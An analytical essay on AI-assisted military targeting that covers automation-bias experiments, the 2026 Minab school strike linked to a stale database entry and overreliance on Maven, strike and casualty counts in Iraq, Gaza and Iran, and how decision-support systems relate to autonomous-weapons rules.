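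Changing an answer may also have been reasonable, because the participants were unsure of what they had seen, with an average confidence of 55 out of 100, and nobody told them after each round who had been right. Counting disagreements would not have shown them that the robot was unreliable. It disagreed with them in six rounds out of 12, and two independent observers who are each right 72 percent of the time would disagree in about five. The experiment is therefore best read as a test of what people do when they cannot find out how good a machine is. Lavender's users were in a similar position once the army stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior suspects, except that they had also heard that the system was right 90 percent of the time.

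It made no difference to the results whether the robot was physically present or projected on a screen. In the second experiment, people trusted the most human-like of several virtual robots slightly more than the least human-like one. Their opinion of the robot's intelligence mattered more, and those who rated its intelligence highly changed their answers more often.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

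Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a much larger sample of 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. The samples were representative of all adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city residents. Respondents identified aircraft with the help of an adviser. The researchers told some respondents that the adviser was a person and others that it was an AI system, and they also varied how competent they made the adviser sound.

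People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and the description of the adviser's competence also affected the answers.

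An army has to tell its staff something about how well a system works, and a claim such as "90 percent accurate" may make them check less, including on days when a lower threshold has made the claim untrue.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute for military staff because there is no reason to think the two groups would identify aircraft differently, but their main finding gives one. If a person's background in AI changes how much they rely on it, staff who have used one system for years, or who have just finished a short course, may behave differently from the public. The number of people using Maven roughly doubled between January and September 2026, so about half of its users that autumn were fairly new to it.

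The researchers also cite two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles in 2003, which killed three people. Both resulted partly from the system's automated tracking, its friend-or-foe identification equipment, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings, a kind of pressure that someone answering a survey at home does not face.

### Moral advice and factual advice

*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, reports a more reassuring result. Participants faced military ethical dilemmas and received advice from either a robot or a human. Both groups weighed the number of lives at stake against moral principles, but those advised by the robot often questioned its standing to give such advice. One wrote that it "does not know moral correctness". No one in the robot group described following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, for example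 that fewer people would die.

This evidence comes from people's own explanations, and someone swayed by a machine may honestly describe the decision as their own. Holbrook and colleagues directly measured how people's answers changed, which is a better way to detect influence that people do not notice.

Participants in the two studies also had to make different kinds of judgment. One participant in the field study called the robot "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice. Targeting software mostly supplies factual claims of the kind this participant was willing to accept, such as that a building is a military base or that a man is a militant. An officer who would never let a computer decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable might still accept its identification of a building.

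### Conditions a simulation leaves out

Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend their task to model how armed forces identify targets. The task put nobody at risk, and no commander was demanding more names. Differences such as training, legal responsibility and the knowledge that the people in the image are real would probably make professionals more careful than the participants, while others, such as exhaustion, grief and direct orders, would make them less careful.

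It is also hard for an experiment to make mistakes as rare as they may be in practice. The robot's advice was worthless throughout, whereas a real system may be right nearly every time. If one target in 500 is wrong and a reviewer approves 50 a day, the reviewer will see a mistake about once every ten working days. An experiment with 12 rounds cannot create the habit that forms over several hundred checks that find nothing.

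Armies often propose to guard against automation bias by having people form their own view first, warning them that the machine can err, and reminding them that they make the decision. Holbrook and colleagues used all three safeguards in their first experiment, and most people still changed their answers when the robot disagreed. The safeguards were not enough, but because every participant received all three, the experiment cannot show whether they helped.

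Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that education may help, but their study compared people who already differed in what they knew, rather than giving half of them a course and measuring what changed. Feedback is also promising. The soldiers Probasco observed switched algorithms off when they saw the accuracy fall, but she had no comparison group.

A more direct test would be to hide known mistakes in a working target list and count how many the reviewers catch. A headquarters could do this safely in an exercise. The strike on the school in Minab resembled an unplanned test of this kind, with one mistake and many reviewers.

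### A school inside an old perimeter

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood beside a compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The building had once been part of the compound, but walls and separate entrances had cut it off by 2017, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

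The war began on 28 February 2026, while the children were in class. Teachers started sending them home, but many parents later said they had half an hour or less between the first call and the strike. Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian casualties, quotes a surviving teacher who put the first missile at about 11:16 a.m. and the second less than a minute later. The provincial governor gave an earlier time, about 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and some reports mention a third missile.

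Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly hit the school and 12 other structures in the compound. A stray missile is therefore unlikely, and staff seem to have aimed the weapons at the buildings they hit.

The reported death tolls range from 156 to 182:

| Source | People killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as quoted by CNN | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian authorities, as quoted by Human Rights Watch | at least 175 | not given |
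| Iranian state media, as quoted by the Associated Press | 168 | most of the dead |
| Airwars, October 2026 | at least 157 | 123 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April 2026, as quoted by Airwars | 156 | 120 pupils |

The two lowest figures are the most reliable. The prosecutor reduced the official total from 168 to 156, which includes an unborn child, after an investigation that used DNA tests to identify some of the bodies. Iran's government had no obvious propaganda motive to lower its own figure. Airwars identified all 157 people in its count by name, and found independent sources for 152 of the prosecutor's 156.

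### The note in another system

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded the change. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, explains that the analyst used a digital tool with no link to the military's database for developing targets. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody updated its entry, which still listed it as an IRGC facility.

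That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency is replacing it with a more automated one called MARS, but the project is years late. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. Target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was already 10 or 20 years old in some cases, and in 2020 Congress's auditors reported long-standing deficiencies.

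According to the New York Times (2026), the agency had also been concentrating on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, and Iran's navy was not a high priority until President Trump made it one in this war. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military spent two decades on counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for the work. But he said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

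So at least one person did the check properly and got the right answer, but seven years later, the people who relied on the official entry did not have that answer.

### The list for the first day

Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post, reports that staff added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the final weeks before the war. The Minab site had been on file for years, so it was probably not one of them, but the additions meant that reviewers had to divide their attention among more sites.

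The military's databases contained warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Three sources told CNN that there were repeated warnings to verify it again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, adds that two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason, because commanders were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war. They said this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

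Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the command sent this one for vetting, which is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm did not review the Minab site before the missiles were launched either. Torpey reports that these teams had shrunk by about 90 percent in recent years, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one.

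At five minutes per target, searching an online map service and local business listings for 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours. The old team of ten could have finished in less than one 12-hour shift, and the one remaining person in a week. If each target were a compound of 13 buildings, as at Minab, the search would take about 1,080 hours, or nine days for ten people. Staff had spent years preparing for a war with Iran, so time alone does not explain why nobody ran this check.

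Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review told Bloomberg that staff had entered the Minab site into the Maven software along with other candidate targets, and that Maven recommended it for the first day. Work on the target list that used to take hours took minutes. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence, but the officials could not explain why those users expected this.

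It is unclear whether Maven users could see the database warnings that CNN described. If they could not, they might have taken an on-screen entry without warnings to mean that the system had found nothing wrong.

### Human error, overreliance or neither

Reports on the strike differ about what went wrong. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled and checked the target lists. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September cited bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and excessive reliance on Maven. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software.

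Albergotti is right that the original mistake was human. Staff created the entry, failed to update it, and had missed the change in earlier reviews. This is the best evidence against treating Maven as the main cause, since the same entry had passed through a slower process before. But his article came out six months before the officials' account of how staff used the software, and his conclusion that suspicion of AI had "turned out to be wrong" no longer holds. Overreliance on a system is also a human error, so his sources and Bloomberg's may be describing different mistakes.

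Palantir's statement could also be true. If nobody designed Maven to detect outdated records, its failure to detect one was not a malfunction. Two people familiar with the company's contracts told Bloomberg that the government remains mainly responsible for data quality. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that former officials said the systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do, but that the people behind them might be unable to keep up.

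That does not settle whether Palantir and the Pentagon made Maven's limits clear enough to its users. A program can work as specified and still mislead users, for example by showing a ten-year-old label the same way as one from last week. Training materials, screenshots of the Minab entry and the system's logs would show what users saw and what they had been told to expect, but none of these is public.

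The stale entry was probably the only failure necessary for the strike to happen. Overreliance on Maven then removed one chance to catch the error. It is hard to say how good that chance was, because nobody knows whether the same staff would have looked at recent images without the software.

### Bad advice and missing warnings

The Minab strike does not closely match the experiments. In Holbrook and colleagues' study, people formed a view and abandoned it when a machine's output contradicted it. No public account of Minab describes an officer who thought the building was a school but deferred to the software. The analyst who had seen the change was not part of the final decision, and the people who were part of it had no competing belief.

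The Minab case better fits another part of automation bias, which an older study quoted by Horowitz and Kahn calls a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking". People stop looking for information because they assume the machine has already done the search. An experimenter could study this by giving reviewers a program that doesn't flag an outdated record and counting how many open a recent image on their own. Neither of the two identification experiments did this.

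The bypassed warnings are a different problem. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders knew the intelligence was old and went ahead because they wanted targets quickly, so better training in the limits of AI would not have changed their decision. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September worried about the same pressure for speed. They were concerned that human approval may not amount to control when software leaves so little time to intervene.

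The experiments are stronger evidence about how often people defer, since they have many participants and a known right answer. Minab is a single case that drew attention because it went so badly, and it cannot show how many similar mistakes reviewers caught that day. It does show that several layers of review can miss the same mistake if they all start from the same record. If five reviewers each miss an error one time in ten, and their misses are independent, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 cases. But if they all read the same wrong entry and look at nothing else, five reviews are hardly more likely to catch the error than one.

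### Investigations and the unpublished report

Some American staff knew within hours that the United States had probably hit the school, officials told Bloomberg. Within a week, according to Cohen, the military had completed the first two stages of its damage assessment, which pointed to American responsibility. By early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage, in which analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency review all the relevant images and intelligence.

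Cohen's sources suspected damage control. A year earlier, a third-stage assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director lost his job. Another official told CNN that the military had intended a separate, independent investigation to replace the third stage. Either explanation might be right, but the sources also said that Central Command had allowed only a handful of officers to see what investigators learned in interviews, although commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used that information.

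The investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April. An Associated Press (2026) reconstruction in July found there was still no final accounting more than 120 days after the strike. Lawmakers demanded the findings the same month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had still not released it.

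The administration has not accepted responsibility. Trump first blamed Iran. He later said that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused the strike, but doubted that anyone would ever be able to say. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, went further, testifying that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. The mission attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two American strikes. Of these, 22 were in Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab and matches the prosecutor's count.

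The mission also found that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. Recklessness is harder to establish than the point of impact because it depends on what American officers knew. In UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, lists the evidence for the whole report as interviews with 73 witnesses, satellite images, videos, photographs, expert information and 75 documents from Iran's government. She mentions no American targeting files. CNN's account of the ignored warnings would support the finding of recklessness, and the unpublished report could confirm or refute it.

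The White House and the State Department rejected the findings and accused the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, of bias. But the mission's report also found that Iran's government had committed crimes against humanity against its own people, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

### Changes to Maven and to Central Command's reviews

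The Pentagon has changed its software and procedures without publishing the reasons. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes that Palantir, Central Command and the Pentagon's Maven office have made to Maven. The platform can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian or military use. Central Command has added more public sources and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

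These changes address much of what went wrong at Minab. A program that compared the old entry with Google Maps would have had a good chance of finding the school, and it could check every other building on the list with little extra work. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. The Pentagon has not published the number of anomalies or false alarms. If the software flags half the list, reviewers may soon treat its flags as they treated the old warnings.

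Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so when it finds a mistake, a person has to fix the entry, or the wrong label will remain for anyone who uses the database without Maven. The new functions may also encourage the belief that misled staff in February, that the system will catch whatever they miss. That belief will now be partly true, which could make the remaining gaps harder to notice. Maven also does not remove targets by itself, so a commander in a hurry can presumably still approve a site it has flagged.

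## Strike counts and casualty records: pace, scale and civilian harm

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war on Iran, including the school in Minab. Supporters of targeting software cite totals like this as evidence that it is efficient, and critics cite them as evidence that it makes war deadlier, but both arguments depend on what the totals include.

### Targets, strikes and bombs

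Commanders approve only some nominations, and aircraft attack only some approved targets, often more than once. A single attack may use several munitions.

The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that Israel dropped 18,000 bombs in 38 days of the Iran war, in about 10,800 attacks on about 4,000 targets. Those targets had about 6,700 components. A target could be a whole base, and a component could be one building on it. A headline could accurately give the campaign's size as 4,000 targets or 18,000 bombs, but neither number shows how many target nominations the army rejected.

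The ratios also vary by location. The IDF's *Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) reports more than 4,600 strikes in Tehran on over 2,700 components at some 670 "high-value sites", or about four components per site. If those sites are targets in the same sense, targets in the rest of Iran averaged only about 1.2 components.

American totals follow a different convention. The United States reported more than 13,000 targets, and Admiral Cooper testified that it used 13,629 munitions, or about one per target, compared with Israel's 4.5 bombs per target. American crews are unlikely to have needed so many fewer weapons for the same job, so an American "target" is probably closer to an Israeli component or a single aim point. Cooper's number may also leave out some weapons. Either way, the totals do not show that the United States hit three times as much as Israel.

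An army's own strike counts can conflict. In October 2023 the Israeli army announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of the war in Gaza, but it also announced a total of 2,687 for the first five days, a period 20 hours longer.

### Iraq, Gaza and Iran compared

The table's figures for 1991 come from the Gulf War Air Power Survey, and those for 2003 from a U.S. Air Force tally of the invasion. Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis* gives the bomb counts for the campaign against Islamic State and the first week in Gaza. The target counts for Gaza come from the Israeli army. The American target counts for Iran come from US Central Command, mainly from its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026).

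| Campaign | Days | Targets or strikes | Munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | 43 | about 42,000 strikes (980 a day) | about 227,000 (5,300 a day) |
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | about 19,900 aim points (660 a day) | about 29,200 (970 a day) |
| Islamic State, 2017 | 365 | – | about 40,000 (110 a day) |
| Gaza, 2014 | 51 | over 5,000 targets (100 a day) | – |
| Gaza, 2021 | 11 | about 1,500 targets (140 a day) | – |
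| Gaza, first week of the 2023 war | 7 | – | 6,000 (860 a day) |
| Gaza, to early November 2023 | 27 | 12,000 targets (440 a day) | – |
| Iran, US forces, first 24 hours | 1 | over 1,000 targets | – |
| Iran, US forces, to 11 March 2026 | 12 | 5,500 targets (460 a day) | – |
| Iran, US forces, whole campaign | 38 | over 13,000 targets (340 a day) | 13,629 (360 a day) |
| Iran, Israeli forces, whole campaign | 38 | about 4,000 targets (105 a day) | 18,000 (470 a day) |

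O'Connor writes that the American total had reached 13,000 by the one-month mark, but Central Command's own sheets list more than 11,000 on 28 March and more than 13,000 by 6 April. Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026) reported a release covering the first month that listed 12,300 targets and 13,000 combat flights, so O'Connor's figure may be for flights rather than targets.

Air forces reached this pace long before they had machine learning. In 1991 the coalition averaged nearly 1,000 strikes a day for six weeks, about as many as American forces carried out on their first day in Iran. But more than half of the 1991 strikes hit Iraqi ground forces, and pilots did not need a separate file on each tank. Striking a headquarters in a city takes far more preparation. Software could therefore have saved much staff work in Iran without raising the daily number of strikes above the 1991 level.

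The 2014 and 2023 wars in Gaza allow a closer comparison because the same army attacked the same territory. The daily number of targets was more than four times as high in the first weeks of the 2023 war as in 2014.

### The pace in Iran over time

Subtracting each American total from the next gives the rate for each part of the campaign. The results are approximate because Central Command rounds its totals.

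| Period in 2026 | US targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1–11 March | about 4,500 | 410 |
| 12–28 March | about 5,500 | 320 |
| 29 March–6 April | about 2,000 | 220 |

The Israeli figures show a sharper change. An Israeli official told The Washington Post that Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets by 11 March. By the end, the total was 10,800 strikes on 4,000 targets. If the army counted both sets of figures the same way, it had reached 85 percent of its targets in the first 12 days, and most later strikes hit places it had already struck.

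The strike rate fell during the war, as it would if both air forces were working through lists they had drawn up in advance. If the speed of target generation had set the pace, the rate should have held steady or risen as the war supplied new data. The air forces had not run out of capacity. In Defense One's *Hegseth declares 'decisive military victory' in Iran* (2026), the defense secretary says that American forces struck 800 targets on the last night before the April ceasefire.

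### Aircraft, old lists and looser rules

The number of aircraft explains much of the scale. Washington Examiner's *WATCH LIVE* (2026) cites initial estimates of roughly 1,000 sorties a day. NTD's *US Warplanes Struck 200 Short-Notice Targets in Iran, Hegseth Says* reports that once Iran's air defences had weakened, crews could fly directly overhead and drop cheap gravity bombs instead of using scarce long-range missiles. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also credited air superiority with the increase in dynamic strikes, where fast software should matter most.

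Israel dropped about five times as many bombs in the new campaign as in its previous war with Iran, in June 2025. Much of that increase reflects the campaign's length, 38 days compared with 12. The daily rate rose by about 60 percent, from roughly 300 bombs to 470.

Many of the targets predate the software. A former senior official told The Washington Post that the United States had developed plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades, and the two militaries spent thousands of hours building their target lists before this war. In *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Central Command* (2026), the transcript of a Senate hearing, Cooper attributes the campaign's results to months of planning built on decades of experience. He had reason to praise his staff, but he had praised his AI tools just as freely in March.

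Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026) reports that 4,000 of the targets the US hit were dynamic. The other 9,000 or so were presumably deliberate, and software may have ranked and checked many of them without finding them itself.

Rules and staffing changed too. In Gaza, the army raised its limits on civilian deaths, which made far more targets available regardless of the software proposing them. The Pentagon cut its civilian-harm teams before the Iran war, although Central Command refilled "a handful" of the lost posts for the campaign, according to ProPublica. With fewer people to raise objections, a target list may move through review faster even if the software stays the same.

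The opinion piece *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. It links this number to a Reuters story dated 20 March, but the American count was then between the 6,000 targets CENTCOM reported after 13 days and the 11,000 it reported on 28 March, so the figure must come from another source. "Supported" could mean anything from finding a target to showing its position on a map.

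The case that software raised the pace is stronger for Gaza. The Israeli air force ran out of worthwhile targets in 2014, but in 2023 the Gospel reportedly refilled the target bank so bombing could continue. Software seems to have removed a limit that slowed earlier wars. But the army lowered its standards for a worthwhile target in the same week, so part of the fourfold increase would probably have happened with human analysts alone.

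### The exhausted target list

In July, Cooper told Washington that the targets for two weeks of renewed strikes around the Strait of Hormuz were mostly exhausted, according to the original report, Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026). O'Connor applies the remark to the whole list of designated targets in Iran. But Cooper also said that forces had never struck 20 percent of the targets designated for the main campaign, and suggested striking those if the president wanted to resume major operations. One round of the renewed strikes, on 11 July, hit about 140 targets, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Finish Latest Round of Strikes Against Iran* (2026).

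Military Times (2026) reported that President Trump had estimated a lower share in May, saying forces had hit about 70 percent of their targets. If 13,000 targets were 70 to 80 percent of the list, the list had between 16,000 and 19,000 entries.

Planners were still adding targets. EurAsian Times' *U.S. Draws Up New Iran "Hit List"* (2026) describes a new set, most of them much harder to find and destroy than those already hit, including hardened underground sites and dispersed mobile launchers. Software can search images for a launcher faster than a person can, but it cannot find one that no sensor has detected, and it does not establish whether another strike is worthwhile. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

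### The claim that software reduces civilian harm

The Israeli military has said that its AI tools often helped to reduce civilian casualties. For software to reduce the total number of civilians killed by better targeting, four things need to be true:

1. It identifies targets more accurately than staff would without it.
2. It gives better estimates of the civilians nearby.
3. Staff spend the time it saves on checking.
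4. Commanders do not order so many extra strikes that they cancel the gain.

The last condition is a matter of arithmetic:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × average deaths per strike

Suppose 1,000 strikes would kill 400 civilians. If software halves the deaths per strike but triples the number of strikes, 3,000 strikes would kill 600 civilians, 50% more. Halving the deaths per strike lowers the total only if there are fewer than twice as many strikes.

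Faster strikes might end a war sooner and save lives later, which would justify comparing total deaths over whole wars instead of single months. The Iran war is a poor example of faster strikes shortening a war so far, because Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers in late November, nearly nine months after the first strikes.

There is little evidence on the first condition because neither military publishes error rates for its targeting system. Software can detect things that people miss, and Maven's new functions have reportedly done so since Minab.

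The most specific American evidence concerns estimates of which civilians are nearby. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased report by the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The centre built a prototype assistant to help staff analyse data on civilians in an area of operations. In an Army exercise, it cut the time needed to produce an assessment by 97 percent. The centre also used the Maven Smart System to further develop a tool that gives commanders a fuller picture of civilian surroundings. A current defence official said it provided a "better layer of protection".

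This is promising because an assessment can protect people only if it arrives before the strike, and Israeli officers said they often lacked the hour it took to trace a building's residents by phone. But the 97 percent figure measures only time. Comparing the assessments with who was actually present in the exercise would show whether they were accurate.

The centre's staffing suggests that the third condition may not be met. The centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, while it was developing the assistant. Nine people with the tool might produce as many assessments as 40 without it, but the time saved would then only make up for the lost staff, leaving none for extra checking. Officials also told The Intercept that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

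### Tools designed to prevent harm

Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser who warned that American reports undercount misidentified targets, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. Lewis said militaries rarely ask for software features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them.

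Such a feature might delay a target nomination until someone had opened a recent image, or search public maps for schools and clinics. Another might monitor the edge of a drone's picture and warn the crew about people walking towards the target. That warning might have saved some of the people in Khan's cases who entered the target area at the last moment, and the software would not have had to choose any targets.

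Lewis thinks that whether a person or a machine decides matters less than whether anyone checks afterwards that the decision was right. Without that check, an army cannot tell whether its tools make things better or worse. His argument allows that AI can reduce harm, but whether it does depends on what an army uses the software for. An army might use the same images and the same model to produce more targets or to look for reasons to reject them.

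### Gaza and earlier campaigns

Israeli officials argue that civilian harm in Gaza is similar to or lower than in comparable wars, and that Hamas makes it inevitable by operating among civilians. Airwars tested the comparison against ten years of its own records. It counted at least 5,139 civilian deaths in 606 incidents in Gaza from 7 to 31 October 2023. Its previous deadliest month on record was March 2017 in Iraq, during the battle of Mosul, with at least 1,470 civilian deaths.

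The table uses Airwars' totals to separate the number of large incidents from how deadly they were.

| | Iraq, March 2017 | Gaza, 7–31 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed, at least | 1,470 | 5,139 |
| Incidents with 10 or more deaths | 46 | 195 |
| Average deaths in those incidents | 29 | 20 |
| Incidents with 20 or more deaths | 26 | 65 |
| Average deaths in those incidents | 41 | 33 |

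Airwars concludes that Gaza was also deadlier per incident, and a somewhat larger share of the lethal incidents there did kill at least ten people. But these large incidents killed fewer people on average than those in Iraq. Gaza's much higher total came mainly from having four times as many large incidents. So even if software had made individual strikes in Gaza less deadly, the increase in the number of strikes would have outweighed the improvement.

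Public records include names for about 90 percent of the victims in the Gaza incidents but only 4 percent of those in Mosul, so researchers may have missed more deaths in Mosul. The Gaza count is also incomplete, because Airwars had yet to publish another 200 incidents from those weeks. The National (2024) reports that 75 percent of the names Airwars gathered from public reports also appeared on the Gaza health ministry's first list of the dead, which gives the Gaza count some outside confirmation.

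Al-Quds' *Israel killed more than 5,000 civilians in Gaza in October 2023* (2024) adds that the 606 incidents included only 32 to 60 reported militant deaths, or about one for every 85 civilians at the higher count. That ratio does not describe the whole campaign, because Airwars collects incidents in which civilians were harmed and leaves out strikes that killed only fighters. Families also may not publicly identify a dead relative as a fighter.

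Counts of deaths per air strike have a related bias. Action on Armed Violence, a British research charity, compiles them from English-language news reports of strikes that hurt someone. It warns that in an intense war the media may report only the most catastrophic strikes. The average then rises partly because smaller incidents go unreported.

Airwars also compared its records with more than 600 clips of strikes that the Israeli army had released to show its precision. It matched the footage to at least 17 incidents that killed 448 or more civilians, including at least 204 children.

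### The Israeli database of dead fighters

The Israeli intelligence database that +972 Magazine reported on in August 2025 allows a different estimate of the civilian share of deaths. Of the 47,653 people it listed as militants, it marked about 8,900 as dead or probably dead by May 2025. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. If the other 44,000 or so were all civilians, they made up 83 percent of the total.

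That figure assumes that the army had identified every fighter it killed. Some were probably never identified by name, and counting them would lower the civilian share. The ministry's count also omits civilians whose bodies remain under rubble, and including them would raise it. Israeli officials had publicly claimed about 20,000 dead militants, which would make the civilian share 62 percent.

The army first responded without disputing the figures, then told The Guardian that they were incorrect, without saying which ones. Its reply would be more convincing if it had included a corrected number. But readers could learn little about software from even an exact figure, because the total includes people killed by artillery, in ground fighting, and by air strikes on targets that analysts had chosen by hand.

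### The dead in Iran

The World Health Organization put the death toll in Iran at 3,375 before the ceasefire collapsed in July, according to The Intercept. American and Israeli forces had used about 31,600 munitions, or roughly nine for each death.

The rate in Gaza was much higher. Israel dropped 6,000 bombs there in the first week, and American intelligence put the total at 29,000 by mid-December. If the pace was steady after the first week, about 13,000 bombs had fallen by the end of October. Airwars' minimum count would then mean one civilian killed for every two or three bombs.

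The Iran campaign was large and fast, yet it killed far fewer people per bomb than the one in Gaza. Both used AI-assisted targeting, so its presence cannot explain the difference. The types of targets offer a better explanation. Caine listed more than 1,500 air-defence targets, 450 missile storage sites and 800 drone storage sites, according to AP's *By the numbers*. Together these make up about a fifth of the American total, and many were probably far from any home. In Gaza, the Israeli army bombed family houses in one of the most crowded places in the world.

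The Iranian toll is also uncertain, because it does not separate soldiers from civilians and American forces have done little to investigate. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that when Cooper was asked in the Senate about a New York Times count of 22 damaged schools and 17 damaged medical facilities, he answered that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions". The number of investigations is a poor measure of the number of incidents. Cooper also said that the United States could not corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents that harmed civilians, though some were probably Israeli strikes.

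### Data that could isolate the effect of software

In both wars, rules or staffing changed along with the software, and a casualty total combines the effects of all these changes. To separate them, investigators would need a record of every strike, including those that harmed nobody, showing whether software or a person first proposed the target, how long each reviewer spent on it, what civilian harm planners expected and which rules applied that day. Someone outside the targeting staff would then have to count the dead. Investigators could compare strikes proposed by software with strikes proposed by people on similar targets in the same week.

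A command could get a clearer answer from a trial that adds a safeguard, such as a warning about old records, to a random half of its target nominations. The other half would go through the normal process, so no target would receive less checking than it does now.

Such a trial could be small. In Khan's survey in northern Iraq, one strike in five killed a civilian. If a tool cut that to one in ten, a trial of about 200 strikes with it and 200 without would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Rarer mistakes are much harder to study. If one target in 500 is misidentified, detecting a drop by half would take about 23,500 targets in each group, and the two air forces together reported only about 17,000 in Iran.

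The Pentagon was building a data platform for civilian harm to manage some of this information. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the platform was on track for initial use on 1 October 2025, until Pentagon offices ended its funding. In May 2026 the inspector general recommended a plan to bring the department into line with the federal law on civilian casualties. The under secretary for policy did not agree that the department needed such a plan.

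## Whether decision-support systems should be regulated with autonomous weapons

Suppose software scores a man as a likely militant. An officer listens to a few seconds of the man's voice and approves him as a target after 20 seconds. A pilot who has only coordinates and a time then bombs the man's house. Rules on autonomous weapons would not cover this strike, because one person approved the target and another dropped the bomb.

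The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which governments have mandated to promote the laws of war, uses a typical definition. It counts a weapon as autonomous only if the weapon needs no further human intervention after activation (ICRC, 2026). The officer's approval counts as a human intervention, however brief it is and however little the officer knows.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same way. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It could therefore apply to a guided bomb, or to a missile battery that points out targets to its crew. A program that ranks names on a headquarters computer is not normally part of a weapon system, so the directive does not cover it.

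The same machine can also be a decision-support system in one mode and an autonomous weapon in another. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the example of the Patriot air-defence system. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to fire at a target the system has selected, while in auto-fire mode the system fires by itself.

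### Common rules

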